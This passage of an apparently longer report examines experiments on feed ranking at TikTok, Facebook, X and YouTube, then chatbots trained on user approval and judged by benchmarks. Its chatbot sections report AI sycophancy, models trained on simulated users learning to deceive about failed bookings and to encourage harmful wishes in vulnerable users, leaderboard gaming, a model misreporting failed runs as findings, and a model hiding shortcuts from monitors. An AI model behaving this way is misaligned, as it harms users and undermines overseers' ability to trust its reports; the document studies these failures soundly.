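The document describes a review of the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok had randomly assigned him to the control group in January 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. In a letter to TikTok's executives, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal cite the review's finding that 73% of the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or personal struggles (U.S. Senate, 2026). Nearly 10% broke TikTok's own policies, which *Senators press TikTok over withholding of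 safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) identifies as its rules against normalising suicide and self-harm.

The design was an ordinary holdout. The senators accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but they object to this test's apparent purpose and to the inclusion of minors. The size of the control group also matters. If half of all users open the app on a given day, TikTok could reliably detect a change in daily use of about 0.04 percentage points with a control group of 15 million, and one of about 0.12 points with a group a tenth as large. On these assumptions, TikTok could have left 13.5 million fewer people without the safeguard if it had accepted a less precise estimate of how much the safeguard reduced use.

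The senators asked for the results of comparing the two groups. Those results could show whether the safeguard reduced exposure to such videos, though no one can tell from one death whether the safeguard would have prevented it.

*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that thousands of TikTok users, including children, turned on a tool called "Algo Refresh" to reset their recommendations. According to New York's lawsuit against the company, which a judge unsealed in October, some got a version that did nothing, and TikTok compared the groups' time on the site and advertising revenue. A product manager had objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control.

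TikTok has broadly denied these allegations by New York, and says that it regularly tests new features, as most companies do. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that it ran tests in which some users "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them.

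The document's phrase "delicate balance" is strong evidence that TikTok weighed users' safety against its ability to measure growth. That was a conflict of interest in how TikTok ran the test, regardless of the result. The phrase is weaker evidence of what TikTok would have done with the result, since about 90% of American users were not in the control group. In their letter, the senators also ask whether TikTok has ever dropped or significantly changed a safety feature after finding that it could reduce engagement. A documented case would show that the conflict decided what TikTok launched.

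## What experiments show about the effects of feeds

Platforms do not publish most of their long experiments, so public knowledge of how ranked feeds affect people comes mainly from academics. Some change how a feed orders its posts while people keep using it, which is the only way to isolate the effect of ranking. Others pay people to leave the platform for a few weeks, which measures the effect of the whole service, including the time it takes up and the contact with friends it provides.

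### Three experiments on Facebook during the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of consenting users for three months. The lead academics controlled the analysis and took no money from Meta, and Meta could not block publication. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's appointed observer, Michael Wagner, who thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. He still called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

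The first experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some users a chronological feed. Its sample had about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The second removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. The third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), included 23,377 Facebook users and, for half of them, lowered the ranking of everything from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics.

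The table compares each change with Facebook's usual feed. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other.

| Change to the Facebook feed | Time on Facebook | Share of posts from like-minded sources | Share from untrustworthy sources | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | −20% | 53.7% → 48.1% | +70% | No detectable change |
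| No reshared posts | About −5% | 53.7% → 51.1% | −31% | No detectable change |
| Like-minded sources ranked lower | No significant change | 53.7% → 36.2% | −28% (repeat posters of misinformation) | No detectable change |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological feed cut time spent on Instagram by 10%. Some of that time went to other ranked feeds. According to Iyer's summary, time on TikTok rose by 36% and time on YouTube by 20%, though these increases came to only about two and six hours, respectively, over the whole study.

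Facebook's ranking had mixed effects on content. The chronological feed had more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, but almost half as much uncivil content. The ranked feed may have shown fewer posts from untrustworthy sources entirely because of its quality terms.

Removing reshares also cut political news in people's feeds by more than half, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, and participants knew less about the news. (Iyer notes that the effect on news knowledge was not statistically distinguishable from zero once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users.) Reshares carried ordinary journalism as well as the large amount of misinformation that Facebook's own staff had found.

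The third experiment made the largest change to what people saw. On a typical day, an average participant in the treated group saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 143 of 267 in the control group. Posts from neutral sources replaced more of the like-minded posts than posts from opposing sources did. Treated participants also reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, which partly offset the reduction.

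Nyhan and colleagues then looked for effects on eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (SD) on any of them, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. An effect of 0.12 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. None of their 272 estimates for particular groups, such as people with extreme views or low digital literacy, was significant.

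They suggest some reasons for this. Politics made up a median of only 6.9% of the posts people saw on Facebook, and Facebook is one of many sources of information. People are also hard to persuade during a bitter election. Extreme echo chambers were less common than many people assume, since only about a fifth of American users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

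These results strongly suggest that Facebook could not have quickly reduced polarisation in 2020 by changing its feed in one of these ways, but they are much weaker evidence that ranking had never contributed to it. Most participants had already used Facebook for years, and Nyhan and colleagues warn that reducing exposure to like-minded posts may not have an equal and opposite effect to increasing it. They chose not to test an increase for ethical reasons.

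### Meta changed the ranking during the study

Researchers who use a control group normally assume that nobody changes what that group gets. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), a critique of Guess and colleagues' chronological-feed study, points out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election. Meta intended these "break-glass" measures to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

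Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news links and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. The ranked feed may therefore have shown unusually little untrustworthy news for much of the experiment, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, equivalent to the 70% increase in the table. As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes had reduced such content by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less without them, roughly half the measured gap. The drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, so the true correction is probably smaller. The two studies also measured untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in false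 stories after the election could have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that comparison with another ranking system might have given different results. That general caution was reasonable, but readers could not have learned from it that the system had changed halfway through. The criticism weakens the findings on attitudes less, though it means that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an emergency version of Facebook's ranking and so cannot show whether the ordinary version affected anyone's views.

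Bagchi and colleagues also point out more generally that academics register their study plans in advance, but platforms do not have to announce changes to their algorithms, and a company that knew it was being studied could behave better during the study. The episode also shows that Facebook could reduce misinformation when it chose to. Some employees have claimed that it later withdrew the safeguards to promote growth.

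### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most experiments on feeds take the algorithm away from people who already use it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also switched it on for people who had been using a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one.

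This gave the researchers two experiments. One compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compared people who switched the algorithm off with people who kept it on. In the table, a positive number for attitudes means a shift towards conservative positions.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (SD) | Effect of switching off (SD) |
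|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Views on policy and current news, combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.00 (not significant) | +0.00 (not significant) |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

One of several political questions in the combined score asked people to rank policy areas. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 42.5% of the priorities were issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, compared with 37.8% among those who left it off. People who switched it on were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans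 and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

If the algorithm's effect lasted only while people used it, switching it off should have moved views about 0.12 SD to the left. The researchers found no such shift, even though the group whose algorithm was switched off was three times as large as the other, which let them measure its average more precisely.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each feed. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those on the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the liberal share was only one percentage point higher on the algorithmic feed. News organisations' posts made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of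 the chronological one, and political activists' posts made up 27.3%, compared with 21.5%. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would continue to see in a chronological feed.

To check this last step, the researchers looked at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment.

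The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in views. Only some participants let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed, a difference of about ten people. The 24% who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else. Reweighting the sample by age, education and other characteristics did not change the results, but it cannot correct for personality. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many of these users had probably seen it before, so it is a little surprising that seven more weeks had a lasting effect.

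Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual conventions but had appeared after just seven weeks (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). No one knows whether they would grow over the following years or level off as people finished adjusting whom they follow.

Removing the algorithm did not change political attitudes, which agrees with Meta's results. No version of the experiment affected affective polarisation. The new finding is that people's views on particular issues changed when they began using the algorithm, though their party loyalties did not. Because everyone stayed on X, this is an effect of X's ranking, but not necessarily of ranking by engagement. Conservative posts may have ranked higher because they got more reactions or because of some other feature of X's system. An earlier study found that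 Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences cannot be the whole explanation.

### Provocative posts and people's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the engagement signals themselves. In the autumn 2024 study that X's former head of product responded to, the researchers asked 715 users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in each post in the users' feeds. For posts from accounts a user followed, they estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

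They compared the order in which people ranked their values with the order in which the algorithm favoured them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 would mean they were reversed.

| Compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
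| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an overall correlation of 0.30. But the posts the algorithm selected from those accounts had a slight negative correlation with their values, at −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and disfavoured posts about caring and dependability.

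Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they also replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. An angry reply could therefore bring a user more posts like the one that provoked it.

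Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the university's account of the research, goes further and states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The correlations for likes and reposts show the opposite. The claim is at best true of Democrats' replies, and the evidence for that is slim because the researchers recorded only 961 usable actions by 149 people. Replies, at 6.8% of those actions, would number only about 65.

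The main finding has stronger support. A second, preregistered study again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), though the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. But nobody assigned users to different reply weights, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. A post that clashes with someone's values also isn't necessarily meant to provoke. The earlier audit of Twitter, in which readers rated the posts themselves, is better evidence that the ranking selects for anger.

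### Rabbit holes on YouTube

Many people fear that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step towards extreme videos. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) mentions two ways of studying this: audits that trace routes through recommended channels, and records of what people watch.

In 2020 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an audit of more than 330,000 YouTube videos and 72 million comments. Many people who commented on white-nationalist "alt-right" channels had earlier commented on milder channels that criticised progressive politics. Recommendations led easily from the mildest channels to intermediate ones, but the researchers could reach the alt-right only through suggested channels, not suggested videos. The comments show that people moved towards extreme channels but not that recommendations caused the move, and the audit did not use personalised recommendations.

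A year later, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. Viewers of far-right videos made up a small, stable share of YouTube's news viewers, and the researchers found no sign that recommendations systematically led people to such videos. What viewers watched on YouTube matched what they read elsewhere on the web.

Annie Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after studying the browsing of 1,181 people. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw a recommendation for an extremist video. The data came from 2020, after YouTube had announced changes to recommend fewer conspiracy theories and similar videos, so they don't cover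 how its recommendations behaved when the company first switched to watch time.

All of the evidence above is observational. Naijia Liu and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that resembled YouTube, and reported in 2025 that politically slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. These experiments isolate the effect of recommendations, but only over a short period and with an algorithm the researchers built. Gauthier and colleagues summarise research on YouTube as finding little evidence of filter bubbles. If recommendations led even a small share of users to extremism, that could still matter on a service with billions of users, but average effects are a poor way to detect it.

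### Leaving the platform altogether

In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. They recruited about 2,700 people, and the main comparison covered the roughly 1,660 who were willing to leave for less than $102. Those who left gained roughly an hour of free time a day. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. An index of their political polarisation fell by 0.16 SD, and their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 SD.

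Another team, led by Nejla Asimovic, tried the same thing in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, during a week of commemorations of the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook became more hostile to other ethnic groups, especially if few people from those groups lived near them. For people in such areas, Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met members of other groups.

The largest test, part of the 2020 project with Meta, included 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. Researchers picked some of them at random to leave the platform for the six weeks before the election. The effects on polarisation were close to zero. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump slightly, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. In a later paper on the same experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that an index of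 happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram, compared with people who had left for only the first week.

These results concern social media use in general, because people who deactivate lose messages, event invitations and arguments as well as the ranking, and gain time for other things. Their improved mood could come from any of these changes. Of the feed experiments, the one on X measured well-being directly and found no significant effect in either direction. An operator that replaced its ranking would therefore have little reason to expect the benefits that people get from leaving.

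Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving a platform might change political views when switching to a chronological feed does not, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts the algorithm led them to follow. This explanation fits their own results and the 2018 experiment, but not the near-zero effects on polarisation in 2020.

### Adolescents

The experiments so far involved adults, and the evidence on teenagers is mostly correlational. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents. The adolescents' use of digital technology, which included more than social media, explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06.

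An average this small can hide larger effects at particular ages. A 2022 study by Orben and colleagues followed more than 17,000 young people in Britain and found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use later, so part of the correlation probably comes from less satisfied young people using social media more. A 2023 review by the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population, but accepted that the platforms could harm some young people.

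Almost none of this research separates the effects of ranking from those of everything else a teenager does online. A survey of hours per day counts an hour of messaging friends the same as an hour of recommended diet videos, so it can't show whether a different ranking target would help. Companies could find out by comparing young users with and without a particular safeguard, as TikTok did, but they seldom publish such results.

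### Effects that spread between people

Nearly every experiment described here assigns individuals to different feeds and compares them. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that this method cannot measure the effects on society that most people worry about. They compare it to testing whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at a few substations. The rest of the grid would compensate, and no blackout would occur. Raising demand at enough substations would make the whole grid fail, including the control substations, so the two groups would look alike in either case.

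The problem can be written as an equation. Let Y be how polarised a person is, T be 1 if that person's own feed is ranked and 0 if not, and F be the share of the person's contacts who have ranked feeds. In the simplest case,

$$Y = a + d\,T + s\,F$$

where d is the direct effect of one's own feed and s is the effect that arrives through other people. In the 2020 experiments, fewer than one in 10,000 of Facebook's American users had an altered feed, so F was practically 1 for everybody. Comparing the groups therefore reveals d and nothing about s. If d were 0.01 SD and s were 0.10 SD (invented values), the experiment would find an effect too small to detect, while removing ranking for the whole country would change polarisation by 0.11 SD.

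Ranking can affect people indirectly, through what others share and post. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through ranked feeds and reshared. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues raised this limitation themselves. Publishers and political parties also told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had altered what they posted.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues add two problems of timing. First, people may not change back when the cause goes away. A long-time user of a language app who stops for a week will still speak the language, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. The lasting changes in whom X users follow are a real example. Second, early effects can reverse later, as they did in Facebook's notifications test.

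None of this is evidence that large hidden effects exist. In the equation, s could also be zero, or negative if friends with different views have a calming influence. If every null result could be dismissed this way, the argument would be impossible to refute, so it needs support from studies designed to detect effects on groups. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting whole clusters of connected people and giving everyone in a cluster the same feed, together with simulations and observational data.

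They also point to natural experiments, in which social media or fast internet reached some places earlier than others for unrelated reasons. These have fairly consistently linked social media to lower trust, more hate crime and more support for populists. In one of the best known, Luca Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's opening to American colleges one after another from 2004, when whole groups of friends joined at about the same time. They reported in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is close to the 0.09 SD that individuals gained by leaving Facebook in 2018, so in this case the effect on whole groups was not dramatically larger. Ranking by engagement can't have caused the effect, because Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, after the rollout period they studied.

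## Chatbots trained on approval and scored by benchmarks

Chatbot developers, like feed operators, can measure people's reactions more easily than the benefit people get. They therefore train chatbots partly on approval and judge them partly by benchmarks, which are standard, scored tests.

### From ratings to a training target

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developer next trains it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the developer needs a way to score answers.

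The scores usually come from a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number, r, such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If one response's reward is 1 point higher than another's, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time. When the developer trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, the raters' approval becomes the target.

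Approval is a reasonable proxy for helpfulness, since people usually dislike answers they can see are wrong or useless. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this proxy can fail. People may reward answers that confirm their biases. They may rate an answer before its bad effects appear, or without seeing what the chatbot did. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose.

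Developers can get ratings from paid annotators or from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users' ratings are free, and users know better than an annotator what they needed. But users are more likely than annotators to want to hear that they are right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

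OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a ranking score shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

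Changes that are harmless on their own can add up, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change adds approval to the total score with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still wins, 0.95 to 0.87. If a second change adds another 0.3 to that weight, the flattering answer wins, 1.14 to 1.10, though neither change alone would have reversed the order.

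An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account is more tentative about the cause. Neither reports the effect of removing only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the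 update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the updated model to earn better thumbs ratings, so flattery would tend to improve the result. The testers' impressions were more useful because nobody had trained the model to please them.

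Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a case from Bloomberg in which the model praised hunger to a user pretending to have an eating disorder. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. These examples show how bad the answers could be, but neither they nor OpenAI's accounts indicate how many people received harmful advice.

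By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour, including its personality and its tendency to deceive, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new models early. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of personalities.

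Letting testers block a launch is probably the most useful of these changes, because the launch decision then depends partly on a measure the model was not trained to optimize. Measuring long-term satisfaction may reveal advice that users come to regret, but it would miss flattery that they continue to enjoy.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested a more extreme version of this kind of training the year before. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model towards highly rated conversations and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

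| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Say the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

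The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, even though most of that behaviour went against its safety training. Similar problems appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such ratings. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions it received and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

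Average approval is highest when a model treats the two groups differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful answer earns a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, and an encouraging answer earns one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable:

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Careful with everyone | 69.0% |
| Encourage only vulnerable users | 70.4% |

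The last policy would look like a small improvement in an A/B test, and 98% of users would notice no difference. Training on paid annotators' ratings carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the annotator and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

One way the researchers then tried to prevent the harm was to mix in standard safety data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the total data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were exploitable, those scores were the same as before the training. A developer who relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

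In another approach, a second language model removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it also changed how the model deceived users. The model stopped saying that failed bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The results are strong evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted harm if a few users reward it, but they do not show how many real users would. Williams and colleagues point to a study with real people by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

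### How flattery affects the people who receive it

Real people seem to rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on conflicts between people. Participants considered hypothetical conflicts in one and discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot in the other. In both, they rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, on average, than non-sycophantic ones.

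The flattered participants also became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more willing to use it again. Stated willingness does not show how often people would return. Still, the findings suggest that ratings and retention could both favour the answers that most damaged participants' judgement.

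None of the personal traits the researchers checked significantly changed these effects. The preference for flattery appeared to be general, whereas in Williams and colleagues' main example a few unusually dependent users rewarded bad answers. A general preference is harder to fix by identifying and protecting a vulnerable group.

The same research found that 11 leading models of 2025 endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Those models have since been replaced. The comparison does not show how much of their agreeableness came from training on approval. Models can also learn flattery from the text they are first trained on.

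In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with political topics in experiments with more than 3,000 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and short conversations with these chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain. Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased. If users can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, asking them to rate its honesty won't solve the problem.

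### Choosing the best of 27 models

Companies, too, can aim for approval. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By 2025 its ranking greatly influenced the industry and the press. The site turns votes into scores with the same kind of formula as a reward model. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes.

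*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models on the site in early 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

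To test how much a company could gain by publishing only its best score, researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model in the ranking. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company that published the higher score and withdrew the lower one would have gained four places by luck.

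Entering more copies would inflate the best score further. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average, through the same effect as in the example of the best of a thousand posts. Further votes after release would gradually correct this error. But testing many versions also leaves the company with the one that best suits Chatbot Arena's voters, and further votes would not correct that. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

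Companies also receive the prompts that people enter when their models take part. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of these prompts and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together accounted for 8.9%. The prompts can help a company prepare, because people often ask the same things. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

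The researchers then trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
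| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the site's data doubled the win rate without improving the exam score. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model improves on material like its training data but not elsewhere. That is plausible, but a multiple-choice exam and open conversation test quite different skills, so some of the gain may be a real improvement at answering the kinds of questions people ask chatbots. Also, a language model judged the ArenaHard answers in place of people.

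Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after Cohere's model seemed to be getting too few contests. Their experiment with identical copies is still convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of which model is better. They recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

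### Equal on an index, unequal at work

An index that combines many benchmarks is harder to game than a single leaderboard, but it can still be a poor guide to useful work. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested both models and four others on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and neither met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

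The percentages are the share of requirements that a model's work met, and Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why work that meets most requirements can still be unusable. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Scored against a list of requirements, this work might get credit for running the experiment and writing it up, even though its main conclusion was wrong.

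Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how much useful work models do. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, much as schools teach pupils for a test. Only the last is an example of Goodhart's law. The first two would leave a gap between scores and useful work even if no developer had aimed at a benchmark, and Epoch's results can't show how much each of the three contributes.

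Combining scores also hides differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company choosing a model for programming by its overall score would have picked the weaker one.

The individual benchmarks may have faults too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch had reviewed eight of them. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

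Epoch's work tests are also a small sample, with 11 tasks in the October round. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks based on professional work in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. A different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first, although it did badly at software engineering. The 17-point gap is therefore good evidence that models with equal index scores can perform unequally, but weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

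Hand grading helps only if graders can see what went wrong, and training can make mistakes harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for what it wrote about taking shortcuts. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but there was no sign that it took fewer.

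## Ranking by something other than engagement

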